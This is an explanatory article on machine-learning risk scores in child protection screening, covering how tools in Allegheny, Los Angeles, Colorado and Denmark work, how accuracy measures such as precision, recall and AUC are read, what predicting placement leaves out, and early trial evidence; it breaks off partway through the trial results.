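# Machine learning decision support for frontline social workers: accuracy, explanation and the communication of risk scores

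## What the tools predict and where social workers use them

Child protection agencies have to decide, many times a day, which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate and which to close. Workers still make these decisions, but since 2016 some agencies, mostly county agencies in the United States, have also given them a computer-generated score that ranks each case by how likely some serious later event is. Most of these tools predict placement, a child's removal from home into foster care or other out-of-home care. The score comes from a predictive risk model, a statistical formula that an algorithm has fitted to several years of past cases, and it is higher when a case's records resemble those of children who later entered care.

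Most of the evidence on these tools comes from hotline screening in a few US counties, and the tools' developers took part in much of the research.

### From the hotline call to a possible placement

A case begins with a referral, in which somebody tells child protective services that an adult may be abusing or neglecting a child. One referral can name several children. The agency then screens the referral, deciding whether to investigate ("screen in") or not ("screen out"). Agencies differ considerably in how often they screen referrals in. *When Help Comes Home, Part 4* (Project Milk Carton, 2026) quotes federal figures showing that US agencies screened in 47.1 per cent of referrals in 2024, while Missouri screened in 73.4 per cent.

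Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, has used a model at this stage since 2016. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services described the procedure in a 2024 review of research on its tool. The call screener records the incident, the alleged victims, the alleged perpetrator and anyone else involved, checks these details with the caller and against official data, and adds other members of the household. The screener then matches the names against the county's data warehouse, which pools records from several public services. The screener generates a risk score, a whole number from 1 to 20, only after the referral is complete. The tool covers referrals that Pennsylvania law allows the county to dismiss, and the county makes more than 80 intake decisions a day.

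Screeners sometimes see a risk label instead of a number. If the score is 18 to 20 and a child under 16 lives in the household, the software shows a high-risk label and preselects investigation. If the score is 12 or lower and every child is at least seven, it shows a low-risk label and preselects dismissal. A score of 10 for a household with a toddler therefore appears as the number 10, with no default. Supervisors may override both defaults, and the county says they do so regularly.

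After the county screens in a referral, an investigator assesses the family. The agency may then close the matter or open a case and provide services, and in the most serious situations a judge may order a placement. In Allegheny, neither the investigator nor any later caseworker sees the score. It can influence whether an investigator visits the family, but it does not directly influence what the investigator concludes.

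Los Angeles County uses its model after the screening decision, once an investigation has opened. Emily Putnam-Hornstein, a social work professor who helped to build the model, described its use in CELCIS's *Emerging Insights*, a webinar series from a Scottish centre for children's care and protection. A supervisor in the county oversees 20 to 40 open investigations at a time and depends heavily on what caseworkers choose to bring up. Every night the model scores the newly opened investigations, using records that go back to 1998, and the supervisor receives an email about the roughly one in ten that rank highest. The county tried this in three of its 19 regional offices before extending it. The email is meant to prompt closer supervision of an investigation that is already under way, which is a much milder step than a default to investigate.

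Most agencies that adopt a model start at intake, according to the advocacy group FREOPP (2026), which also lists in-home services and foster care oversight as possible uses. A result from one use does not carry over to another, because the decision, the person making it and the information that person has already gathered are all different.

### What goes in and what comes out

Allegheny's first model drew on nearly 77,000 referrals from 2010 to 2014. For each one the developers had about 800 pieces of information that were available at the time of screening, such as the number of earlier referrals, and they knew what had happened to the children afterwards. The algorithm searched for the combination of items that best separated one outcome from the other. For a new referral the model then estimates a probability:

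*p* = P(placement within two years, given the records available at screening)

The developers turn *p* into a score by sorting cases by *p* and dividing them into twenty equal groups, or ventiles. Cases in the lowest group score 1 and cases in the highest score 20. A score of 20 therefore means that the referral is in the top 5 per cent. It does not show whether the chance of placement in that group is 15 per cent or 50 per cent, a difference that matters a great deal when people without statistical training have to read the score.

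The best event to predict is not obvious. Allegheny at first predicted both placement and a further referral, but later dropped referral because a high score could reflect things other than serious abuse or neglect. Placement requires a judge to find the danger grave enough to order it, and it leaves a clear record, which undetected abuse does not. But it is a decision by the child protection system as well as a sign of harm to a child. Shion Guha, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, objected in the CELCIS webinar that models of this kind often learn the pattern of interventions and miss the underlying harm. His objection has some force in the United States, where more than 75 per cent of children in foster care entered it over "neglect" allegations. Many of those allegations stem from poverty, such as unstable housing or too little food, according to a United Nations report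 summarised in StateScoop's *Why don’t more child welfare agencies use predictive risk models?* If an agency has been quick to remove children from poor families, a model that predicts its placements perfectly will reproduce that tendency.

### What the worker has and the model lacks

Above all, the screener has heard the allegation, including what the caller saw, how recently, and how sure the caller sounded. The models in use take structured data, meaning facts that fit in a table, such as an earlier finding of abuse or whether the mother spent part of her childhood in care. Rhema Vaithianathan, an economist who develops these tools with Putnam-Hornstein, said in the webinar that her team had left out caseworkers' written notes, partly because older software handled text badly and partly because the notes contradict each other. For example, one visitor to a home might record signs of drug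 use when the next records none.

If a doctor calls about an infant with a broken arm and no agency has ever dealt with the family, the risk score may well be low because there is little history to score. Vaithianathan named sexual abuse as a real instance of this problem, since families facing that allegation often have no history in the records. Conversely, a complaint about an untidy house may produce a high score if the family has ten earlier referrals. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Wildeman, 2026) analysed transcripts of caseworkers' discussions, in which workers who disagreed with a score said that it overemphasised the past and lacked context.

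The model can draw on historical records that screeners don't have time to read in full. Before 2016, Allegheny's screeners had access to these records, and the county required them to review the relevant ones, but they could not get through everything in the time they had. The county reports that in those years they screened in almost half of the lowest-risk referrals and screened out one in four of the highest-risk ones. A model assigned those risk levels, so the figures show that screeners and the model often disagreed. They are evidence of screeners' errors only to the extent that the model was right.

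### Checklists filled in by hand

US agencies began to adopt formal risk assessment in the 1990s, before these models, and most still use a form that a worker completes by hand. The best-known form is part of Structured Decision Making (SDM), a set of assessment tools that about two thirds of US states use in some version. The worker answers fixed questions about the family, each answer has a fixed weight, and the total determines the level of risk.

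Such a form can have as much statistical basis as any algorithm, since its designers may have derived the weights from past cases. It differs from a predictive risk model in where its information comes from. A worker gathers and enters the answers, so the form can include what a caller has just said or an investigator has just seen, but it has to be short. Some items call for opinion, and workers make mistakes or may choose answers that produce the total they want. A model needs no manual entry and can draw on hundreds of items, but only those already in the files.

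The Allegheny County Department of Human Services adds that almost no jurisdiction has validated its checklist on local cases. It also cites a 2018 Californian comparison by Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues, in which the children a model ranked highest entered foster care more often than an equally large group identified by the SDM form. The county runs a model and Putnam-Hornstein builds them, so neither is a neutral judge of checklists. Allegheny used no assessment tool before 2016, so its before-and-after figures compare a model with unaided judgement. They cannot show what a model would add in the many states that already have a form.

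### Adoption and policy in 2026

The US government's main argument for replacing checklists is that they work poorly. The Administration for Children and Families (ACF), the federal agency responsible for child welfare programmes, held a roundtable in December 2025 and published a brief, *Modernizing Child Welfare Technologies and Tools*, in March 2026. The brief describes checklists as slow to complete, prone to human error and of "minimal predictive accuracy", and automated models as more accurate, more consistent and far less work. Beyond screening, it lists staffing and matching children with foster carers as uses for the models. It is more cautious about children's outcomes, stating that trials and quasi-experiments indicate a "potential" to improve safety. The claims about accuracy and safety rest on different kinds of study, and the models could be more accurate without making children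 safer.

On 28 May 2026, ACF (2026) announced 6 million dollars for pilots. ACF's *Predictive Analytics in Child Welfare Demonstration Grants* (2026) requires agencies to evaluate their projects and to say how they will recalibrate the model over time, how they will set and check the thresholds for high risk, and where staff can override the model. OFA Peer TA's *ACF Awards $6 Million to 10 Jurisdictions* (2026) lists the winners: Indiana, Missouri, Nebraska, New Jersey, North Carolina, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas, the District of Columbia and the Muscogee (Creek) Nation. Each receives about 600,000 dollars for three years from 30 September 2026, according to StateScoop's *ACF awards $6M for testing predictive analytics in 10 child welfare jurisdictions*. Some will score hotline calls and others will work on foster placements or caseworkers' paperwork, so the programme will produce fewer than ten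 tests of risk scores at screening. States can also claim back half of certain costs from the federal government without winning a grant.

Only a handful of US child welfare agencies had adopted predictive tools in August 2026. Of the 21 agencies at the December roundtable, StateScoop counted four whose states had counties using them. At the time, Idaho was planning a statewide launch for March 2026, with separate modules for intake, supervision and tracing family relationships. Erin Dalton, who directs Allegheny's department, told StateScoop that other agencies hold back because they distrust their own data. Linda Spears of the Child Welfare League of America, a coalition of child welfare organisations, said in Route Fifty's *HHS wants states to use more predictive analytics in child welfare* that the tools can be useful but warned that they will not fix every cause of poor decisions in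 a field that is short of staff.

England had its own, earlier wave of interest in predictive tools. By the late 2010s, at least five councils had developed predictive software for child safeguarding, as BASW, the British Association of Social Workers, noted at the time. The University of Bristol's *The (problematic) rise of predictive analytics in children’s social care* lists budget cuts and inquiries into child deaths among the reasons. Interest has since moved to general assistants and note-taking tools. In the Local Government Association's *Data and digital maturity in children’s social care* (2026), a survey from November 2025 that 110 of 151 authorities answered, 79 per cent said that their children's services used AI. Of those, 95 per cent used Microsoft's general assistant Copilot and 53 per cent used Magic Notes, a note-taking tool for social work. Only 10 per cent of all respondents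 rated their services at the level where predictive analytics support decisions, and probably fewer have a risk score, because the survey's description of that level also covers several other things.

Central government in England has taken no position comparable to ACF's. Councils that want to build a tool can consult the Department for Education's non-statutory *Guidance for developing data analytics tools* (2024). The department's *AI and Technology in Children's Social Care* (2026), a call for evidence that closed on 1 May, acknowledges that the department has "limited information" on what councils do. Social Finance's *Facilitating the national conversation on AI in children's social care* (2026) describes the discussions that the department then commissioned with hundreds of social workers, managers and data staff. These dealt mostly with recording and transcription, and participants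 treated the central place of professional judgement as a "red line".

Guha reported that many children's aid societies, which provide child welfare services in Ontario, face pressure to use general chatbots in their decisions. In this respect Canada resembles England more than the United States. He added that some societies also run algorithmic risk tools, and that the province's human rights commission has criticised risk assessment in child welfare, whether done on paper or by computer. By 2021, Joanna Redden of Western University in Ontario and her colleagues had found 61 automated systems that public bodies in several countries had paused or cancelled, some of them in child welfare.

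### Measuring accuracy on one example

Whether any of these agencies should use a model depends first on how often the model is right, which can mean several things. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 referrals, 50 end in placement within two years. The model flags 100 referrals, including 30 of those 50.

| | Placement | No placement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 880 | 900 |
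| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

In an example of 1,000 cases, a model flags 100, and the event it predicts happens in 50, including 30 of those flagged. Precision is the share of flagged cases in which the event happens, here 30 of 100, or 30 per cent. Recall is the share of cases with the event that the model flagged, here 30 of 50, or 60 per cent. Accuracy in the narrow sense is the share of all cases that the model sorted correctly. These are the 30 flagged cases with the event and the 880 unflagged cases without it, or 91 per cent of the total.

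The last figure, accuracy, is the highest but the least informative, because placements are rare. A model that flagged nobody would be right about the 950 children who stayed at home and so would be 95 per cent accurate, but it would miss all 50 who were placed. Precision and recall avoid this problem, though raising one tends to lower the other. Flagging all 1,000 referrals would raise recall to 100 per cent but reduce precision to 5 per cent. A precision of 30 per cent is therefore better than it sounds, since a flagged family is six times as likely to see a placement as the average family, although 70 of the 100 flagged families will not see one.

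Researchers often report a fourth figure, the AUC, which does not depend on where the agency sets its threshold for flagging a case. It is the probability that the model ranks a random case with the event above a random case without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The example contains 50 × 950 = 47,500 such pairs. In 30 × 880 = 26,400 of them, the model flagged only the child who entered care. In 20 × 70 = 1,400, it flagged only the other child. The remaining 19,700 pairs are ties, with both children flagged or both unflagged. If each tie counts as half, the AUC of the flag alone is (26,400 + 9,850) / 47,500, or about 0.76. The full ranking behind the flag would resolve those ties, and the AUC could then be anything from 0.56 to 0.97. Two models can therefore have the same precision and recall at the flag but very different AUCs, and an agency that acts only on the flag would notice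 no difference between them.

### An accurate score and a useful one

Researchers can calculate all four measures from old records, even in an agency where no worker has ever seen a score. A score's effect on a decision depends on how the worker uses it, and workers can misuse it in two well-known ways. Automation bias means following a computer's advice despite available information that shows it to be wrong. It leads to omission errors, where a worker fails to act on a case because the tool did not flag it, and commission errors, where a worker acts on a case because the tool wrongly flagged it. In the example, the 20 missed children could be subject to omission errors and the 70 unneeded flags could lead to commission errors. Algorithm aversion means disregarding a computer's advice even where it would improve the decision. It usually takes many cases with known outcomes to tell whether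 a supervisor is overriding flags out of aversion or for good reasons.

A model can also have an excellent AUC and change no decisions, if its scores are high only for families whose danger any screener would quickly recognize. The caseworkers in Wildeman's transcripts paid attention to very high and very low scores and disregarded those in between, so any accuracy the model had in the middle of the scale went unused. A screener's more urgent question is whether a child is safe tonight, and a probability of placement over two years does not measure that.

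A tool can also help workers when its predictions are mediocre. One Los Angeles supervisor told Putnam-Hornstein that finding a family's history used to take 41 clicks and takes one with the new tool. That saving comes from gathering the records in one place, so it would remain if the score were removed. Studies that give workers a score and a summary of the history together are therefore harder to interpret, because either could have caused an improvement.

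In Ontario, Guha and his colleagues tested AI tools that draw on administrative data and written case notes, and compared the results by how long and complex the cases were. The tools performed worst on the longest and most complex cases. Guha argued that these are the cases social workers need help with, because they already handle the short and medium ones well. His tools were not the placement models used in Allegheny or Los Angeles, so the finding does not transfer directly. But each of the four measures is an average over all cases, so it would hide the same weakness in any model that had it.

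## Tests of the models on past case records

To test a model on past records, researchers take several years of closed cases, fit the model to some of them (the training set) and use it to score the rest (the test set), whose outcomes they already know. All 24 models in the main English test failed, but developers in the United States and Denmark report good results. The results differ partly because the researchers measured success differently. A harder problem for all these tests is that agency records show what agencies did and only indirectly what happened to children.

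### The English test

What Works for Children's Social Care, an English research centre, built models with four local authorities over 18 months and published the results in September 2020. According to CYP Now's *Machine learning in children's services* (2021), practitioners in each authority chose two outcomes to predict, eight in all. Each prediction was made at a point where a social worker had to decide whether to intervene or how much. Most of the outcomes were later escalations of the case, such as a child protection plan or the child entering care. One was whether a family that had successfully finished early help, a lighter form of support, would be referred to statutory services within 12 months.

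The researchers decided in advance that a model would succeed if its average precision (explained below) exceeded 0.65, though they considered even that too low for practical use. None of the 24 models met this threshold. Ten had an AUC above 0.65, but the researchers called this an "easy win" because the high scores came mainly from the many children who were not at risk.

Community Care's *‘No evidence’ machine learning works well in children’s social care, study finds* reports that the models missed four out of five children at risk on average (a recall of about 20 per cent) and that six in ten of their flags were wrong (a precision of about 40 per cent). The precision is respectable because seven of the eight outcomes occurred in only 2 to 7 per cent of cases, so a flagged child was several times as likely as the average child to have the outcome. The recall is more worrying, because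 a social worker who took the absence of a flag as reassurance would have been wrong about most of the children whose cases later escalated.

Michael Sanders, one of the researchers, told Community Care that anyone who believes such models work should now publish how effective theirs are. Some developers have published results, mostly using a different measure.

### Why average precision and AUC disagree

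To calculate average precision, rank the cases from the highest score to the lowest and go down the list. At each case where the event happened, work out the precision among all the cases down to that point, then take the average of these figures. If *E* cases had the event and the *i*-th of them stands at rank *r*ᵢ, then

average precision = (1/*E*) × Σ (*i* / *r*ᵢ)

For example, a model might rank ten children by risk and place the two who later enter care second and fourth. The precision is 1/2 at second place and 2/4 at fourth, so the average precision is 0.5. The AUC compares each child who entered care with each child who did not, which makes 2 × 8 = 16 pairs. The child in second place outranks seven of the eight who did not enter care and the child in fourth place outranks six, so the AUC is 13/16, or 0.81.

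Placement would be rarer if the list held the same two children but ten times as many others, with the others' scores distributed as before. Ten children would then stand above the first of the two and twenty above the second, so the two would rank 11th and 22nd. The precision would be 1/11 at the first and 2/22 at the second, and the average precision would fall to 0.09. The AUC would be (70 + 60)/160, which is still 0.81. The model would separate the two groups as well as before, but a worker going down the list would meet ten children who stayed at home for every one who was placed.

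Both measures are valid, but AUC describes the model's ability to rank cases, while average precision describes roughly what a worker would find near the top of the list. Their chance levels also differ. A random ranking has an AUC of 0.5 whatever the outcome, but in a large set of cases its average precision is about equal to the share of cases with the event. The English researchers set the same threshold, an average precision of 0.65, for all eight outcomes, which was a very demanding standard for most of them. It is about four times the chance level for an outcome that occurs in 17 per cent of cases and more than thirty times the chance level for one that occurs in 2 per cent.

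### American and Danish results

Allegheny County reported an AUC of 0.72 for its model in 2019. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, cite that figure alongside 0.76 for the model in a large Colorado county where they ran a randomised trial. The Colorado model used fewer kinds of information, but its developers fitted it to about 500,000 child-referrals from across the state, and Grimon and Mills attribute its slightly higher AUC to the larger sample. Even so, if one child in a pair had the predicted outcome and the other did not, the model would give the wrong child the higher score about a quarter of the time.

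A Danish study reports both kinds of measure, which makes these figures easier to compare with the English ones. Rosholm, Bodilsen and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive risk modeling for child maltreatment detection and enhanced decision-making*, used 173,044 referrals from 2016 and 2017 to predict whether a child would be removed from home within four months. Their best model had an AUC of 0.87, well above that of either American model. The area under its precision-recall curve, which is nearly the same thing as average precision, was 0.23. This is about seven times the chance level of 0.0335, the share of test referrals that ended in removal, but it is far below 0.65, so the model would also have failed by the English researchers' standard.

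Of the 10 per cent of referrals with the highest predicted risk, about 18 per cent ended in the child's removal from home. Flagging these referrals would have caught roughly half of all removals, but more than four in five flags would have been for children who stayed at home. Whether that is accurate enough depends on what the flag leads to. A flag might justify having a supervisor reread the file, but hardly a presumption that the child is in danger.

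The choice of measure doesn't fully explain the difference in results, however. Fourteen of the English models failed to exceed an AUC of 0.65, so they also ranked cases less well than the American ones. They may have had too few cases, since each authority could supply only three to seven years of its own data, and CYP Now reports that more cases might have improved just over half of the models. The English models also predicted different outcomes, some of them milder or vaguer than placement, such as a case being open within 12 months of a decision to take no further action. But one authority's model was designed to predict entry to care, and it failed to meet the threshold for success, like the others.

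The Danish results suggest that linked data from other public services improve accuracy less than one would expect. Such data can include criminal history, as in the administrative data on Allegheny's families described in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020). When Rosholm and colleagues restricted the Danish model to the kinds of information that caseworkers may legally use, the AUC fell only from 0.87 to 0.86. A simpler model with seven variables, nearly all of them counts of recent referrals, services and removals, still reached 0.82. Extra data helped most with children who had no previous contact with child protection, raising the AUC from 0.86 to 0.90. These two figures are less certain because only 0.65 per cent of those referrals, or about 116 in the test set, ended in removal.

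The Danish AUC may also overstate the model's accuracy. Removal within four months is probably easier to predict than removal within two years, and the model used the type of concern in the current referral, which the Colorado model did not have. The researchers divided referrals from the same 21 months at random between training and test sets, so the test does not measure how accurate the model would be on later cases, after policies and staff had changed. Some of the English models were fitted only to earlier cases for this reason.

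AUC also does not measure whether the probabilities behind the scores are right. The Colorado tool displayed a 48 per cent chance of removal within two years for a score of 20, and 14 per cent for a score of 15. If the scores of the children in the trial were evenly spread, the top score would imply the removal of 2.4 per cent of all the children, and scores of 15 to 19 would add at least 3.5 per cent. The county removed 2 per cent during the trial. This does not prove that the probabilities were too high, because the trial lasted 17 months, many children joined it late and their scores may have been lower than average. But multiplying every probability by three would leave the AUC unchanged, so an agency has to check the probabilities separately against its own recent cases.

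The rarity of maltreatment is an even bigger problem outside hotline screening. Allegheny's Hello Baby programme uses a model to choose families for preventive help before anyone has reported them. Vaithianathan, Benavides-Prado and colleagues (2025), in *Using a Predictive Risk Model to Prioritize Families for Prevention Services*, point out that maltreatment is uncommon even among families who qualify for intensive home visiting under the usual simple criteria. A model with the same AUC as a hotline screening tool would wrongly flag many more families in this setting.

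### Comparisons with workers and checklists

A mediocre model might still be better than the people or forms it is meant to help, but few studies test this directly. The Californian comparison that favoured a model over the SDM checklist is one, though a developer of such models led it. Rosholm and colleagues looked for cases that Danish caseworkers seemed to have missed. Of the referrals that led to no intervention during the four-month investigation period, 15.2 per cent led to one shortly afterwards, and the researchers counted these as caseworker errors. More than 60 per cent of these cases were in the top fifth of predicted risk, where a random score would have put 20 per cent.

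This is decent evidence that the model picks up something caseworkers overlook, or at least act on late, but weaker evidence that it makes better decisions. Some of those families may have been coping during the investigation and run into trouble later, in which case the caseworker made no error. The 60 per cent figure also leaves out every case except those where caseworkers supposedly failed. A fair comparison would include the families that caseworkers rightly left alone but the model would have flagged.

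It is hard to compare models with workers using old records because the workers' decisions helped to produce the outcomes. If a worker judges a child to be in danger and arranges effective help, the child may stay safely at home, and the records make the worker's judgement look mistaken. Grimon and Mills tried to estimate what would have happened if the Colorado county had followed the scores alone, and concluded that workers with access to the tool probably did better. Their estimate relies on the trial rather than on a test on old records.

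### Placement as a substitute for harm

Placement is a problematic outcome to predict because it is an agency's decision as well as a sign of harm. *Using family network data in child protection services*, which describes another predictive model, acknowledges that such an outcome reduces a complicated set of events to a yes or no, and that biases in reporting, decision-making and recording have already shaped it.

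Choosing placement as the outcome to predict may also explain why the AUCs are so high. *Failing Our Youngest* (Hansen, Sinatra and Sekara, 2024) cites an earlier project in which 160 research teams used rich data on thousands of families to predict how children's lives would turn out. The best predictions were only slightly better than a simple benchmark's. An agency's next decision should be easier to predict than a child's life, because the people who make the decision read much of the same file that the model uses. Rosholm and colleagues take the small benefit of extra data as a sign that caseworkers already base removals largely on sufficient information. A less flattering explanation, also compatible with a high AUC, is that the model has learned caseworkers' habits.

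### Families nobody investigated

Placement has another drawback as a test of screening decisions. Workers in the Colorado county screen out about 70 per cent of referrals. If a child in a screened-out referral is in danger, no investigator visits the family to recommend placement, so the records show no placement.

Suppose two children live in equally dangerous homes and the model gives both a score of 19. The agency investigates one family and removes the child, but screens out the other. A test on past records then counts the first score as correct and the second as a false alarm. If the same cases go into the training set, the second family becomes an example of low risk, and families like it will get lower scores in future.

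The gap is not total, because families are often referred again. Children in the Colorado trial had an average of 2.2 referrals during the trial, so a danger that workers missed the first time may come to light later. The direction of the error is also unclear. Undetected harm among screened-out families makes some accurate scores look wrong. But if screeners tend to investigate families with long histories, and the model relies on the same histories, placements will cluster among high-scoring families partly because those families were investigated more often. This makes the model look more accurate than it is.

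The second effect can become stronger once an agency starts to use a score. A worker may intervene because of a high score, the intervention then enters the records as the predicted event, and the next test counts the prediction as correct. Hansen and colleagues call this self-validation. Allegheny reduces the problem by hiding the score from investigators, but the score still affects which families they visit. The developers of the family network model left previous referrals out of its inputs so that earlier suspicion of a family would not directly affect later suspicion.

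### Checks against hospital records

Developers' best reply to these objections is that the scores also predict events that agencies don't control. Grimon and Mills linked the Colorado scores to statewide hospital records that the developers had not had, and built an index from six kinds of hospital contact associated with maltreatment, including injuries, intentional harm and emergency visits that better care at home might have prevented. Children with higher scores later had higher index values, and this held across the main racial and ethnic groups, both sexes, and richer and poorer families.

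The comparison used the trial's control group, in which workers could not see the scores, so the result can't be explained by the scores influencing workers' decisions. An earlier study by Vaithianathan and colleagues also linked a model's scores to hospital visits. Moon, Saxena and colleagues objected in *Beyond Predictive Algorithms in Child Welfare* (2024) that child protection services had probably intervened with high-risk families, which would confound the association. That objection has less force in Colorado. Successful intervention should reduce injuries among high-scoring children, which would weaken the association. Intervention can also bring a child to a doctor for an old untreated problem, but Grimon and Mills left out the first 30 days after the referral to avoid counting such visits.

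A hospital visit is still a rough sign of maltreatment. Of the children in the trial, 43 per cent had at least one visit after their referral, and children get injured or have asthma attacks for many reasons, some of which are more common in poor households. The result shows that the scores contain information about children's health, but a screener cannot use it to work out how many of the children with a score of 20 are being harmed.

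Rosholm and colleagues made a similar check with a wider range of outcomes. Referred children with scores of 9 or 10, on a scale of 1 to 10, had 5.9 times the odds of becoming a victim of crime in the following year as those with scores of 1 or 2. Among those aged 15 and over, they had 8.4 times the odds of facing a criminal charge. The pattern was much the same for children whom the agency had left alone, so removal was not the cause. But the model's inputs in this check included the child's own criminal, health and school records. Past offences and illnesses naturally help to predict later ones, so the check would have been more convincing with the restricted model. The researchers describe such associations as necessary but not sufficient for a model that predicts maltreatment.

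### The audit of a Danish tool

Michael Rosholm had earlier led a project that produced Decision Support, a tool for Danish caseworkers. Two municipalities, Silkeborg and Hjørring, tried it on 208 cases in 2018 and 2019. Hansen and colleagues obtained its formula through a freedom of information request. The training data were too sensitive to release, and the project team declined to share its code or any evaluation results. Hansen and colleagues therefore could not measure the tool's accuracy, but they could use the formula to score invented children.

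The tool predicted whether a placement, a severe notification (the Danish term for a referral) or the start of a preventive service would occur within 180 days. The developers' method selected nine of almost 300 variables, and the child's age had the largest weight. A 12-year-old with one notification for something like truancy scored 7 out of 10, while a newborn whose parents had a reported substance abuse problem scored 6.

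This follows from the formula, in which each year of age adds about 0.011 to the raw score. A 17-year-old therefore starts about 0.19 above a newborn, which is about as much as a notification of physical or sexual abuse adds. During the trial, the tool gave a two-year-old the lowest possible score, 1, after a report of suspected neglect, although the social worker had rated the child's risk at 9.

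This is an example of the proxy problem. Danish authorities receive more notifications about teenagers and place more of them, so age does help to predict the outcome the tool was designed to predict. The large weight on age would therefore improve the tool's results in a test against that outcome. An earlier version had an AUC of about 0.75, close to the Colorado model's, but no one could have detected the problem with the newborn from that figure. In the later national study, Rosholm and his colleagues recognised that removals are concentrated among teenagers and newborns, and they report that their main conclusions hold after adjusting for age.

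Some of the audit's other criticisms are less damaging. The developers standardised the variables (converted them to a common scale) before they separated the training and test sets, so a little information leaked from one to the other. Hansen and colleagues cite research in which this general kind of leakage inflated AUCs by up to 0.35. The effect here was probably tiny, because the mean age of 120,000 cases hardly differs from the mean age of 70 per cent of them, and the type of regression that set the final weights gives the same predictions on any scale.

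The auditors also object that severe notifications appear both among the inputs and in the definition of the outcome. Using past events to predict new ones of the same kind is legitimate if the developers keep the two apart in time, but it means the tool partly predicts who will be reported again. The refusal to release an evaluation is a more basic failing, because it left the municipalities' caseworkers with no independent way to judge the scores. The team paused plans for a further trial with a new version after legal experts questioned whether it could test the algorithm on real cases.

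### Case notes and language models

Nearly all of these models don't use caseworkers' notes, which many critics have suggested contain information missing from the tables. In the English test, adding text from social workers' reports and assessments improved some models and made others worse. This surprised Sanders, who had found a clear benefit from text in earlier work in a single borough. He suggested to Community Care that changes in staff, recording systems and styles of practice make old notes a poor guide to new ones.

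In a 2024 study of an agency in the American Midwest, Moon and colleagues compared how well case notes and checklist scores predicted whether parent and child would be reunited. The records covered 277 families who received help to get their children back, and more than 80 per cent of the families succeeded. Parents used one checklist to rate their own attitudes to parenting, and caseworkers used the other to rate how the family functioned. A program sorted the words in the notes into 19 topics and calculated how much of each family's file dealt with each topic. The researchers then made predictions using the scores, the topics or both.

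| What the model used | Overall accuracy | Share of families not reunited that it identified |
|---|---|---|
| Parents' checklist | 86.4% | 16.7% |
| Caseworkers' checklist | 80.6% | 9.1% |
| Topics in the notes | 70.2% | 35.7% |
| Both checklists and the topics | 80.0% | 0% |

The rows show results for random forests, which combine the results of many decision trees. The high accuracy of the checklist models is misleading in the way described in the previous section, because they predicted reunion for almost everybody. The models that used notes found more of the families who were not reunited, but wrongly predicted failure for 23 per cent of those who were. Random guesses with the same rate of false alarms would have found 23 per cent of the families who were not reunited, so the models that used notes were only modestly better than chance.

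Even this small advantage is uncertain. The percentages imply that the parents' checklist identified one family out of six and the notes identified five out of 14. Such small numbers are weak support for Moon and colleagues' conclusion that child welfare agencies should move away from prediction. The results are evidence against using these two checklists to predict reunion. Parents want their children back and the caseworkers' job was to help them, so both had reasons to give favourable ratings. The study is weaker evidence against using written notes, because a list of topics discards most of what a note means. A file mostly about parental visits looks the same in such a list whether the visits went well or badly.

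Language models can take more of that meaning into account. For *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026), Moon, Tamura and colleagues worked with a large Canadian agency that wanted to know why some families stayed in its care system for so long. Because the notes were confidential, they used Llama 3.1, a small model with 8 billion parameters that runs on a local computer. They gave it two tasks, neither of which was to predict an outcome.

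The first task was to mark which themes, such as health, custody or conflict at home, appeared in each note. The results were plausible and useful. In short cases, the notes stayed close to the family's service plan, the list of goals that worker and family agree at the start. In the longest cases, the notes moved away from the plan as new problems arose, such as an arrest or a return to drug use. However, the researchers only spot-checked the theme labels, so their exact accuracy is unknown.

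The second task was to decide whether a note showed work or progress on a particular activity in the plan. To check the model's answers, a researcher read all 6,031 notes from 100 cases. In short cases, the model and the researcher agreed on 80 per cent of notes, and Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.60. In cases that lasted between about eight and 13 months, kappa fell to 0.40. The model wrongly marked 47 per cent of the irrelevant notes in those cases as relevant, compared with 27 per cent in short cases. This fits the remark by Guha, one of the study's authors, that such tools do worst where workers most need help.

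Some of the errors came from the set-up. The researchers had removed names to protect families, so if a plan required the father to attend counselling, the model might accept a note that anyone had attended. It also failed to recognise local abbreviations for hospitals. A larger and newer model would probably make fewer mistakes, and access to names and a glossary would help any model. Other disagreements would remain. In one case, the plan required the agency to involve the parents with a family mediator, but the caseworker reluctantly mediated between them herself. The researcher who labelled the notes could not decide whether that counted as progress and asked colleagues at the agency, who explained that managers and frontline workers might answer differently.

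## Randomised trials in working agencies

A randomised trial can show how risk scores change workers' decisions, which old records of decisions made without a score cannot. Chance determines which referrals come with a score, so the two groups of families otherwise differ only by luck. At least three research teams have run such trials in working child protection agencies, all in US counties, and workers responded to the scores differently in each. In the trial with the best data on children's health, hospital visits fell even though workers did not investigate high-scoring families more often.

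### The Colorado trial

The trial by Grimon and Mills ran from November 2020 to March 2022 in one of Colorado's largest counties, and about 170 workers took part. Three or four teams meet there each weekday morning to go through the new referrals and make the screening decisions. Each team has about six members, including a supervisor. One member reads the caller's account aloud, others look up the family's history, and another types notes as they talk. During the trial, a member then looked up the referral in the tool. For some families the tool displayed a score for each child, with the highest score most prominent. For the others it displayed none, and the note-taker was supposed to write "No Score". The team then deliberated until everyone agreed on whether to investigate.

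The county encouraged teams to consult the tool but did not require them to. Workers knew what kinds of records the model used and that it had no information about the current allegation, but they got no explanation of why a particular score was high or low.

The trial randomised whole households, and a family kept its assignment at each new referral. The children averaged more than two referrals during the trial, so if each referral had been randomised separately, many families in the group without scores would soon have received one, and the researchers could not have followed the two groups' health over time. The final analysis covers 4,681 children on 2,832 referrals.

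Teams did not always use a score that was available. Their notes record it for 73 per cent of the children whose score they could have seen, and the true figure is probably higher, since note-takers forget things. Grimon and Mills nevertheless compared all the children whose scores were available with all those whose scores were not. Statisticians call this an intention-to-treat analysis:

effect of access = average outcome with the score available − average outcome with it unavailable

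The analysis counts a child as having had the score even if the team never looked at it, because teams may have skipped the tool in particular kinds of case, such as very urgent or very simple ones. Comparing only the cases where they looked would bring back the differences between families that randomisation was meant to remove. The analysis also shows managers what happens when staff get access to a tool and can use it as much or as little as they like.

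### Fewer hospital visits, but no more investigations

The main outcome was the index of six kinds of hospital contact described in the previous section. Each kind counts equally, however rare it is. The table gives the average number of visits per child, counted from 30 days after the first referral. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if access to the score had no effect. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant if its p-value is below 0.05.

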